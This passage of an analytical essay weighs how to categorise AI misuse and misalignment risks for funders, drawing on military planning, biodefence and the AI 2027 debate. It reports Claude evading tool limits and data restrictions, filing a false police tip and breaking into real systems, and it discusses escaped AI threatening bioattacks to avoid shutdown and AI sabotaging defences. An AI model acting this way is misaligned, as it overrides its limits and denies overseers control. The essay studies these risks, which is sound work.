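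Colonel Michael Pietrucha made the fullest case against the new method in *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015). He objected that a faceless adversary has no geography, objectives or weak points, so planners can't exploit its weaknesses or work out what would deter it, and they end up comparing weapons with weapons.

His main example is a short-range stealth fighter, which looks like a sensible purchase against a generic enemy with good air defences. It would have been one in Europe in 1990, because NATO had plenty of protected airfields close to the likely fighting. In a war with China, distances are so great that range and payload matter more than stealth, and Pietrucha considers Okinawa, which is within reach of a huge missile force, the only viable base for such aircraft. The fighter would be far less useful there than in Europe even if the enemy's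 capabilities were the same, because the generic category leaves out distance and available bases.

Pietrucha also lists adversaries that the United States failed to deter after 2001, including al-Qaeda, Russia and North Korea. This is weaker evidence because, as he admits, nobody can know who was deterred. Some of those adversaries might also have acted the same way whatever method the Pentagon used.

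Others objected to how the method shifted money and support. Supporters of the ground forces complained that it favoured advanced weapons for future wars over the soldiers then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). General James Mattis suggested that the public was less willing to pay for defence when nobody named a threat. By 2009 the Pentagon under Robert Gates had moved back towards scenarios about specific countries.

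The article defends some capabilities-based planning. At Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing as defence secretary, nobody mentioned Iraq as a threat, but he later fought a war against it with stealth aircraft whose development had begun in the 1970s. The Air & Space Forces Association concludes that planners should mix the two methods.

Pietrucha's own history gives this view some support. He praises AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army designed for a war against the Soviet Union in Central Europe, and writes that it led directly to the force that fought Iraq in 1991. Planners had studied one enemy closely and produced a force that worked against another. The force's breadth came from what it could do, and a different name for the planners' method would not have changed that.

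CSIS calls the argument largely a false debate. Capabilities-based planning, as the RAND analyst Paul Davis developed it, always required people to assess threats. It differed from the older method in covering a wider range of threats, but the 2001 review described it so badly that critics thought it meant planning with no enemy in mind. But the dispute has continued. The National Interest's *Why U.S. Military Strategy Should Return to the Basics* reports that Andrew Krepinevich, a member of a commission that reviewed US defence strategy, criticised his fellow commissioners for slipping back into capabilities-based planning.

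The version CSIS defends is a much better model for AI risk. A funder following it would test respirators or screening against many specific attackers, some human and some not, and merge those attackers only after finding that the defence works about equally well against all of them. Pietrucha's criticism applies to a funder who merges them first and never looks at the individual cases. The comparison is imperfect because deterrence is central to military planning but doesn't affect how well a mask filters air.

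### Two incidents

Ngo gave his talk before there was much evidence about AI agents doing serious harm. Two later incidents allow a modest check of his proposal, because a person wanted the harm in only one of them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

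This supports Ngo's prediction that misuse would increasingly mean telling an AI system to act by itself. However, the people still had to approve the next steps at several points, and they had to check Claude's results because it sometimes overstated or invented them. They also had to deceive Claude at the start by posing as employees of security companies who were testing defences. A misaligned system would not have needed the approvals or the deception.

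Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks, began work on earlier detection, and told the authorities and affected organisations. The label "misuse" predicts the bans much better than the attacker's size does, since bans only make sense if a customer is behind the attack. Ngo assumed that states would have their own AI whatever anyone else did, but this group relied on an American company's product. The group may have found another model afterwards, in which case the bans did little to lower the total risk.

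The other incident is actually several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around data restrictions, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

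One form was a tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out, and one of those pages was about the homicide. Nobody had asked it to mislead the police, but Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it claimed to have seen someone matching a description.

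These actions don't fit neatly into any one of Google DeepMind's areas. Getting around a restriction looks like misalignment. The false tip might be misalignment too, or a mistake by people who let a model practise on live websites. None of the actions was an attempt to grab power, so the concept of a misaligned coalition doesn't cover them.

The company's main response was to limit what its models could reach. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company restricted internet access for internal evaluations, strengthened its monitoring and planned more frequent public reports. It also briefed the White House and notified the agencies. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the company said alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills like searching the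 web and using a computer, although the label "misalignment" would have led most people to expect better alignment training first. Cutting off the internet works whether a model is misaligned, confused or badly instructed.

| Response | Espionage campaign | Unintended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Banned users' accounts | Restricted models' internet access |
| Monitoring | Better detection of users' cyberattacks | Stronger monitoring of models in evaluations |
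| Notification | Told authorities and affected organisations | Told the White House and agencies |

Notification is about the same for misuse and misalignment. Monitoring is less similar, and limits on access share little beyond the name, because banning a customer does nothing about a model in the company's own tests.

Four more serious incidents allow a closer comparison with the espionage group's misuse of Claude, because in them Claude also broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that they happened during tests of Claude's hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow, because Claude kept to the exercises it had been given. It thought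 such actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that protect the released versions. Those safeguards exist mainly to stop malicious customers, but they might have prevented some of these break-ins too, which would count in Ngo's favour. Instead of relying on them, the company built a new classifier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how it detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Much of the engineering may resemble the monitoring of customers, but this classifier detects signs that a model is leaving a test, so it would not have applied to the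 espionage group's use of Claude, which involved no test environment.

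## Biological defence sorted by pathogen, route of entry and attacker

Grouping human and AI attackers together works best for defences that don't rely on anything particular about the attacker, and many of those are biological. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving (a large funder formerly named Open Philanthropy), describes physical defences as "future-proof" in *The Four Pillars*. In that post and two later ones, he divides the risk of a biological catastrophe by type of pathogen, by route into the body and by attacker. Each division covers the same danger but makes different defences look general.

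### Lists of pathogens

The most obvious way to prepare is to list the families of viruses, bacteria, fungi and other pathogens, judge how dangerous each is, and develop vaccines and drugs against the worst ones in advance. Snyder-Beattie thinks this works well for natural diseases but is hopeless against a determined attacker, and he calls such lists fragile.

Nobody can know that a list of pathogens is complete. Scientists have recently warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise them, and Snyder-Beattie thinks most earlier lists would have left them out. An attacker can also respond to the list by choosing a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop.

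Vaccines and drugs look narrow when threats are sorted by pathogen, because most of them work against one pathogen or a few related ones. They also tend to arrive late. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year. Some developers now aim for 100 days, but Snyder-Beattie told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant infected about 80 per cent of China's population within six weeks.

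Whether a defence looks robust or narrow also depends on what counts as one intervention. A single vaccine is narrow, but the ability to design a drug against any new pathogen within days would be about as general as a defence can get. A funder could therefore list dozens of narrow medicines or one broad intervention, rapid drug design, which doesn't exist yet. Snyder-Beattie suspects that it is possible in principle. Anything that copies itself has to take in material from its surroundings, so he argues that some molecule should always be able to jam its machinery, as antibiotics do to bacteria. He calls this the "wrench hypothesis" and admits that it is speculative.

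Snyder-Beattie includes medicines as the last of his four pillars because people can't rely on masks and filters forever. The other three (protective equipment, clean buildings and early detection) are meant to give people time to get medicines ready.

### Routes into the body

However many pathogens an attacker could make, they can enter the human body in only a few ways, mainly through breathing, swallowing and breaks in the skin. Snyder-Beattie considers breathing the hardest route to protect. The lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, and people can boil water before drinking it but can't stop breathing while they clean the air. Rich countries have largely got rid of water-borne epidemics but still have respiratory pandemics.

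Respirators look general when threats are sorted by route of entry, because they protect against almost everything that enters by the most dangerous route. Snyder-Beattie compares several kinds by their protection factor, the factor by which they reduce the number of particles reaching the wearer's lungs. A protection factor of 100 means one particle in 100 gets through.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
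|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Full suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

He prefers the elastomeric respirator, a rubbery mask with replaceable filters. People can wear one for six months without changing the filters, and it may keep for 20 years in storage. If it also filters the air the wearer breathes out, the protection multiplies when two people wear one, so a protection factor of 100 each becomes 10,000 combined. An infected person breathes out a limited number of particles, so he thinks this might be enough to stop any disease from spreading through the air from person to person.

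The cost is modest by government standards. Snyder-Beattie cites studies suggesting that the United States could keep its infrastructure running by protecting between 12 and 45 million people while everyone else stayed at home. He thinks manufacturers could reach a price of $10 per respirator, at which 30 million would cost $300 million, compared with the roughly $10 billion the country spends on missile defence each year.

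People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean indoor air. It can come from filters, ultraviolet light or some disinfecting vapours that appear safe to breathe. In experiments in military barracks in the 1940s, one such vapour cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor closer to 30 in ordinary buildings, because air keeps moving in and out.

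Detection is possible because a pathogen can't cause a catastrophe without infecting many people, and its genetic material then turns up in places such as sewage. Laboratories can find a pathogen that nobody has described before by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. Snyder-Beattie's goal is to recognise any new pathogen by the time it has infected about 0.1 per cent of the world's population. If infections double every three days, the pathogen would then take nine more doublings, or 27 days, to reach half the population. The goal of the best programme he knew of at the time of the interview was 1 per cent, which would leave about 17 days. Earlier detection is expensive, since finding a pathogen when it is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as much sequencing.

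### Earlier classifications by weak point

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts catastrophes by how they do harm rather than by their origin. It describes each scenario by the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. The aim was to find weak points that several dangers share. For example, asteroid strikes, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war have different causes, but all three could fill the sky with dust or soot and ruin harvests. Someone who studied them separately might overlook ways of producing food without much sunlight, which would help after any of them.

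They also hoped to show which experts a government should consult about each danger, and to draw attention to combinations that nobody had studied. But they warn that an intervention doesn't deserve higher priority just because it is relevant to many risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter. They see a shared weak point as a reason to analyse an intervention across all the risks it affects, which takes more than counting categories.

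Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), ask how a danger starts, how it grows to a global scale and how it reaches everyone. Each stage has its own layer of defence: prevention, response and resilience. If a danger gets past the three layers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, each given that the earlier layers have failed, the chance of extinction is

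p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Halving any one of p₁, p₂ and p₃ halves the result, so sorting interventions by layer can make a valuable one look narrow. DNA synthesis screening belongs almost entirely to prevention, one of the three layers, but if it halved p₁ it would do as much good as cutting p₂ and p₃ by about 29 per cent each.

### Pathogens obey physics, but people may not wear masks

A pathogen has to enter a body to infect it, however anyone divides the risk, and a filter removes the same particles whoever released them. But whether people will own and wear respirators depends on budgets, deliveries and habits. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile didn't hold enough N95 masks even for essential workers.

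A simple sum shows how much this matters. If a fraction c of the population wears respirators with a protection factor of 100 and everyone else wears nothing, average exposure falls to

(1 − c) + c/100

of what it would have been. When half the population wears them, that is about 50 per cent. When 90 per cent do, it is 10.9 per cent. Giving those people masks that are ten times better would lower it only to 10.1 per cent, while getting another 5 per cent of the population to wear the ordinary ones would lower it to 6 per cent. The sum leaves out the benefit of filtering what infected people breathe out, which also depends on how many of them wear a mask.

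Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear respirators properly if infection means almost certain death. He thinks COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill millions but not deadly enough to make everyone take extreme precautions. That is plausible, but it assumes people know they are in danger. If a disease spread for months before anyone fell ill, nobody would have a reason to wear a respirator until someone detected it. Filters and ultraviolet lamps, once installed, protect even people who don't know there is a threat.

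He also acknowledges that health workers dislike elastomeric respirators because it is hard to talk through them, and that beards spoil the seal. He says he had not yet worn one for a full working week, and that much of the plan for cleaning the air in ordinary homes has not been put into practice.

The physical argument's factor of 10,000 requires masks on both the person who spreads the disease and the person who might catch it. If mirror bacteria spread through soil and dust, there would be no one at the source to wear a mask. Protection would then fall to a factor of 100, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough.

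### Attackers, with AI set aside

For catastrophes that kill a large fraction of humanity, Snyder-Beattie attributes about 5 per cent of the risk (range 1 to 10) to accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists, 15 per cent (5 to 25) to state weapons programmes and 80 per cent (65 to 95) to non-state actors such as terrorists. He says the numbers rest on rough heuristics and asks readers not to take them too literally. He gives non-state actors the largest share because he thinks they have mostly lacked the technical ability to cause such a catastrophe, and that AI could provide it.

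These shares lead him to recommend DNA synthesis screening, safeguards on AI models and better intelligence work, all of which make it harder for people with few resources to get a weapon. None of these is among the four pillars. The two sets of advice are compatible, since the pillars are a backup in case prevention fails, but a funder who read only one of the posts might conclude that the priority was respirators or screening, depending on the post.

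The name of the state category doesn't show that Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 80 per cent of its risk, or more than 12 of its 15 percentage points, to accidental or unauthorised releases. If he had sorted by intention and grouped those releases with civilian accidents, the combined category would hold more than 17 per cent of the risk instead of 5. Someone promoting stricter laboratory safety rules could cite either figure. The smaller one better represents the risk that most such rules could reduce, because inspectors of civilian laboratories have no access to a secret weapons programme.

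### Adding AI to the list of attackers

The 5, 15 and 80 per cent shares exclude attacks by AI systems acting on their own initiative. Snyder-Beattie thinks these belong in a separate category, which might dominate the other three, but he doesn't estimate its size. If, for illustration, it held half the total risk, each of the other shares would halve.

| Attacker | Share with AI set aside | Share if AI holds half |
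|---|---|---|
| Civilian accidents | 5% | 2.5% |
| State programmes | 15% | 7.5% |
| Non-state actors | 80% | 40% |
| AI systems | not counted | 50% |

Adding AI systems to the list of attackers halves the value of a defence against non-state actors only if the defence does nothing against AI. If a defence removes a fraction s of the risk from non-state actors, a fraction t of the risk from AI systems, and nothing from the other two, its weighted reduction is 0.8s when AI is left out and 0.4s + 0.5t when AI holds half the risk. The two are equal when t is 0.8s, so a defence that works at least 80 per cent as well against AI systems as against non-state actors loses no value when AI is added.

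For instance, a defence that halves the risk from terrorists has a weighted reduction of 0.40 before AI systems are added as a category of attacker. If the defence does nothing against AI systems, adding them lowers the figure to 0.20. If it works equally well against them, the figure rises to 0.45, because part of the share of risk assigned to AI systems came from states and accidents, where the defence had no effect.

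Training a model to refuse harmful requests is close to the first case. DNA synthesis screening could be close to the second if the AI system has to order from commercial suppliers, as one of the two systems in the worked example does. Intelligence agencies can recruit informers inside a terrorist group, but it is hard to see an equivalent for software.

Respirators work equally well whether the attacker is a terrorist group or an AI system, but the plan for supplying them is less suited to an AI attacker. Snyder-Beattie assumes that the world can stop an attacker after the first release, which is reasonable for a terrorist group that every government is looking for. An AI system might be harder to stop because it could be running on many servers. It might also combine a biological attack with cyberattacks or drones, or persuade people that they were working on a cure when they were making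 the next weapon. More people would then have to leave home to fight the AI, so the country would need more respirators than a plan for essential workers provides.

The border between the categories is also unclear. Snyder-Beattie's category of non-state actors covers people "likely with substantial help from AI", and as AI agents do more of the work, analysts will disagree about whether to attribute a case to the terrorist or the agent. Reclassifying a case changes each category's share but not how any defence affects that case.

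### Which human attackers AI helps most

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that the field has concentrated on the wrong non-state actors. He and his colleagues distinguish five types of attacker: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups that are somewhat, moderately or highly capable. AI companies have built much of their testing around novices. Moulange expects AI to help the middle of the range most, because novices will probably fail even with good advice and the most capable groups can already do a great deal without AI.

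His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, describes this as an S-shaped curve, with expertise along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. Advice has the same effect as a little more expertise, so it matters most where the curve is steep. The curve moves with the difficulty of the project. Only a state or a leading laboratory is near the steep part for the hardest projects, while novices might be near it for easier ones. Which attackers AI helps most therefore depends on what they are trying to make, and a division by attacker alone leaves that out.

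The companies argued for testing novices because novices have the most to learn and would therefore benefit first. Moulange suspects that convenience played a part, since undergraduates are cheaper and easier to recruit than people with doctorates. He compares biology with programming, where AI tools have helped professional engineers more than people who have never written code.

The evidence Moulange cites fits his view but is thin. Most published trials with novices found little benefit from AI. In Anthropic's trials with people at doctoral level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no clear difference in early 2025, Claude Opus 4 helped noticeably, and by the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 helped enough to bring the results to around the company's warning line. The samples were small. He also cites a virology troubleshooting test on which specialists answered 22 per cent of the questions in their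 own fields correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 45 per cent. This undermines the old reassurance that laboratory know-how can't be learned from a computer, although a written test can't measure manual skill.

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, one for people with basic training and one for well-funded teams. A lone specialist or a small group falls between them. Safeguards that a company switches on for novices also apply to specialists, but a company that tests only whether its model helps novices may switch them on too late, after the model has already become useful to specialists.

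If Moulange is right, a funder should split the 80 per cent by attackers' expertise before scoring any intervention against it. A safeguard that stops most novices but few specialists would remove much of the risk only if novices accounted for most of that share.

### The list inside DNA synthesis screening

DNA suppliers mostly decide which orders to refuse by comparing each one with a list of known dangerous sequences, so their screening has the same weakness as sorting by pathogen.

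In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that open-source AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software then in use did not reliably detect them. They then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the redesigned versions most likely to still work. They made none of these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

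A funder had scored a measure as effective against anyone who buys DNA, but the measure had a gap that nobody could see from the category "attackers who need suppliers". Once researchers found the gap, they could narrow it without the companies having to rebuild their whole system.

It is uncertain how long such repairs will keep up. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026), which presents a free screening system, screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes screening orders by what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. The number of possible sequences is vast, but a protein must meet physical and chemical requirements to work, and software could learn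 to recognise those requirements. This shift from resemblance to function is the same kind of change as Snyder-Beattie's shift from pathogens to routes of entry. Screening by function is much less mature than respirators, and the proposal would begin with toxins because they are the easiest case.

Snyder-Beattie's general reason for optimism is that checking whether a design is dangerous should be easier than creating it, so AI tools good enough to disguise a pathogen should be good enough to spot a disguised one. He adds that this helps only if someone pays for the checking.

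### Deterrence by denial

Defences can also lower risk by making an attack less likely. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. The attacker holds back because the attack would probably fail, whereas in ordinary deterrence the attacker fears retaliation. The difference matters for AI systems because threats of punishment may not restrain them.

Snyder-Beattie's main example is a misaligned AI system that has escaped from its developer but is "not wildly superintelligent". Other laboratories will soon have more capable systems, so the escaped system's position can only get worse. It might therefore attempt a biological attack even if the attack was unlikely to succeed. Respirators and clean air would make success less likely still.

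Whether they would lengthen them enough depends on what the system has to lose. Let success be worth G to it and failure cost it L, both compared with doing nothing. An attack with a probability p of success is worth trying only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

The system needs a better than even chance of success if L is as large as G, but only a 10 per cent chance if L is a ninth of G. A system that expects its rivals to overtake it has little to lose, so it may be the hardest kind to deter, even though its limited abilities make it one of the easier kinds to defend against. A system that already holds a powerful position has more to lose from a failed attack, but its attack is also more likely to succeed.

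Good defences would also weaken threats. Moulange worries that a misaligned system could prevent people from shutting it down by threatening to release a pathogen. Wiblin recalls that the researcher Carl Shulman thought an AI system with such a weapon could deter interference about as well as a nuclear power can. The threat would be much weaker in a country where everyone had a respirator at home.

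Biological defence helps less if the attacker turns to something else. Someone who switches from biology to a weapon that can't spread from person to person is probably less dangerous, but a highly capable AI system may have other options that are just as bad.

### Who would build the defences?

The most detailed public debate about whether such defences could hold against a very capable AI system began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a misaligned AI system gains the trust of governments, transforms the economy, and in 2030 kills almost everyone, mainly with biological weapons.

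In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. The same scenario has medicine curing cancer by 2029, and Buterin expects a world with that much technology to have far better protection against disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by 3 and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

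He argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI system that already had a strong position from attacking at all, not that people would win easily. He states three preconditions: the AI system must not control local physical security everywhere, be able to hack every country's defences at once, or control information so fully that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore concludes that defence should "armor the sheep" more than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

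Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that careful preparation by a friendly AI could defeat any particular method of attack. His main objection is that the scenario has no friendly AI of comparable ability. The leading systems are all misaligned, and they have bought up, merged with or outcompeted their rivals. They would build the sensors, filters and medicines, and could secretly leave out whatever would stop them. Abram Demski makes the same point in the comments.

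Tom Davidson doubted that sabotage would be so easy to hide. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI had missed a good idea that the experts had, that would be a warning sign, and the company could retrain the system. Kokotajlo replied that many people would like OpenAI to do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. It could do much more, but they don't agree on what it should do, so its inaction proves nothing. An AI system could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure from nearly all of society would get OpenAI to act, and that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a similar position. Kokotajlo conceded this, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the system.

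Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose, but Davidson thinks six months matters little if building the physical infrastructure for a takeover takes years. Finnveden suggested that several misaligned systems might cooperate against people, and Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and expose the others.

Much of this disagreement is about how capable the attacker is compared with everyone else. Buterin acknowledges that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, and Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy AI. Moulange makes a related complaint about stories in which a superintelligence simply "makes a weapon that kills everyone". Even a very capable system would need DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and defenders could put obstacles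 at each of these steps, so a story that skips these steps isn't yet a threat model.

The next table separates four levels of capability. The entries are rough judgments.

| Attacker | Respirators already in people's homes | New defences built with AI | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with AI's help | Work if people wear them | Available | Obstructs most purchases |
| Escaped AI with roughly human abilities | Work, but other attacks may come at the same time | Available from other AI systems | Obstructs purchases |
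| Leading AI with trustworthy rivals close behind | Buy time | Depend on how fast the rivals can build | Uncertain |
| Leading AI that governments trust, with no such rivals | May save some people, but other weapons remain | Open to sabotage | Probably little use |

The sabotage objection is strongest against defences that don't exist yet. A misaligned system can't tamper with the design of a respirator that someone bought before the system existed. Snyder-Beattie gives another reason to stockpile early, which is that AI speeds up work with information more than manufacturing. Harmful AI systems might therefore design weapons faster than helpful ones could produce masks and filters, even if the helpful ones were smarter.

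A single row for "AI systems" hides these differences. Suppose two people agree that AI systems account for half of all biological risk, and that respirators remove 50 per cent of the risk from the less capable systems and 5 per cent from the most capable. The first person attributes 30 of the 50 percentage points to the less capable systems, so respirators remove 32 per cent of the risk in the row. The second attributes 20, so respirators remove 23 per cent. With the 25 per cent threshold from the worked example, only the first person would count respirators as covering AI attackers.

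## Alignment training, which can lower one risk and raise another

Alignment training might make some threats worse, whereas a respirator rarely would, even if it does nothing about them. The worked example gave alignment training a zero for misuse, which assumes that a well-aligned system is no more useful to a terrorist than a badly aligned one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives reasons to think the entry should be negative.

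### A dilemma or a tradeoff?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI would have a reason to acquire power and resources, because they help with almost any goal, and it may be capable enough to take them from everyone else. An AGI that its developers have aligned would do what the people in charge of it want, which may include ruling over others.

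Alignment training may not lower the first risk or raise the second. Sharadin disputes the first claim, arguing that a moderate amount of power usually serves a goal about as well as an extreme amount, and that trying to seize everything has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the attempt would have few drawbacks for a vastly superior system, and that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure". They accept that a system with a limited goal, or one that acts from habit instead of planning, might be misaligned without being so dangerous.

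The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks alignment raises the risk of misuse by definition, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. Members of the group whose goals the system shares can use it against outsiders, but if that group includes everyone whose interests count morally, there are no outsiders. Alignment also comes in degrees. Developers might align a system well enough to prevent a takeover but not well enough for anyone to carry out a long plan of conquest with it. They might also align it too poorly to prevent a takeover but well enough for someone to misuse it in a single catastrophic act.

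So they call the problem a tradeoff, not a logical dilemma. Whether a technique that lowers one risk also raises the other depends on the technique and who uses it, and only evidence can show whether it does.

How an alignment technique affects misuse and misalignment risk depends partly on whether it produces static or dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares the goals its owners have now, while a dynamically aligned one keeps sharing their goals as those goals change. Dynamic alignment is therefore far more useful to someone whose plan for a coup takes years and needs revising. Static alignment limits that kind of misuse, but the system can become misaligned when its owners change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce.

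### Which techniques raise misuse risk

The basic argument is that nobody can carry out an elaborate plan with an AI system that doesn't reliably follow instructions. Alignment techniques make AI systems predictable and useful for whoever applies the techniques.

The most common technique is learning from feedback. People, or another AI model, compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Developers usually want answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model more useful to everyone, including those who want to harm others. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users get round it with jailbreaks, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, who developed a version called constitutional AI, acknowledged that their method also makes harmful systems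 easier to train.

In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty and strengthen it. The same method can also weaken honesty or strengthen a harmful trait. Corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction from people, has a similar drawback because whoever gains control of the system can redirect it towards any end.

How much these techniques add to the risk depends on how much access a person has to the model. Anyone who can type to a model can try a jailbreak. Retraining it requires at least a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and changing its internal activity requires access to the weights. The developer's staff have all three kinds of access, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard misuse by designers, or by a government that controls them, as the most straightforward case.

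They think some approaches largely avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research, in the engineering sense of keeping a system's behaviour stable under strange or hostile inputs, makes jailbreaks harder without making the system easier to steer. AI control, which limits the damage a system could do even if it were working against its developers, is another candidate. They have most confidence in governance measures, such as less racing between developers, outside risk assessments before release, legal liability and checks on customers, because these seldom lower one risk by raising the other. They note in a footnote that even robustness has a drawback, because nobody can redirect a perfectly robust system whose aims were wrong from the start.

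Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their argument speculative and note that it covers only a few techniques. The argument is also stronger for alignment as a whole than for the next piece of alignment research. An obedient system is plainly more useful to a dictator than one that ignores instructions, but current models already follow instructions well, and funders pay for improvements on them. Alignment projects differ in how much they add to that obedience. Making models follow complicated orders more exactly adds a lot, while stopping them from blackmailing people adds little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, since a large fall in one risk may be worth a small rise in the other.

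### What a merged category hides

Suppose misuse holds 0.5 of all risk and misalignment 0.3, as in the worked example, and that alignment training cuts misalignment by 60 per cent but raises misuse by 20 per cent. (Its small effect on structural harm doesn't matter here.)

| Division | Category | Share of risk | Change within the category | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Misuse | 0.50 | +20% | +0.10 |
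| | Misalignment | 0.30 | −60% | −0.18 |
| Merged | Misuse and misalignment | 0.80 | −10% | −0.08 |

The training removes 0.08 of total risk whether the two dangers are merged or listed separately, because regrouping them doesn't change the weighted reduction. But someone who sees only the merged row learns that the training is mildly helpful and can't tell that it makes the larger of the two dangers worse.

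A funder who sees the rise in misuse risk can pay for something to offset it, such as better protection of model weights. If that halved the rise, alignment training and the added protection would together remove 0.13 instead of 0.08. A funder who sees only the merged row has no reason to look for such an offset.

Merging the two risks also makes the result look more secure than it is. The 10 per cent fall is a small difference between two larger effects, and both are guesses. If the training raised misuse risk by 36 per cent, there would be no gain, and at 40 per cent total risk would rise by 0.02. The split between misuse and misalignment matters just as much. If misuse were 0.3 and misalignment 0.5, the same training would remove 0.24, three times as much, although the merged total would still be 0.8.

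Counting the categories an intervention covers is even worse, because the count doesn't fall when the intervention raises a risk. If misalignment and misuse are separate categories, alignment training gets credit for covering misalignment, and its score is the same whether it leaves the risk of misuse unchanged or raises it by a fifth. A funder who insists on counting should at least record the risks an intervention increases in a separate column.

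Keeping misuse separate isn't always enough, because an intervention can have opposite effects within one category. Ngo's law against open models, for example, helped against terrorists and hurt against states. Suppose the 0.5 for misuse consists of 0.4 from ordinary users and 0.1 from the people who run AI companies. Training that makes a model refuse more requests but also makes it easier for its owners to steer might cut the first by 10 per cent and raise the second by 40 per cent. Both changes are 0.04, so they cancel out and the row for misuse stays at 0.5. A division reveals a harm only if it separates the scenarios where the intervention helps from those where it hurts.

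### Aligned to whom, or to what?

The obvious reply to this tradeoff is that alignment need not mean obedience. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful orders, or to follow principles that its users can't change. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* is an example of the second approach. It describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Anthropic uses it in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

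The effect on misuse then depends on the target. The next table assumes that the training works as intended.

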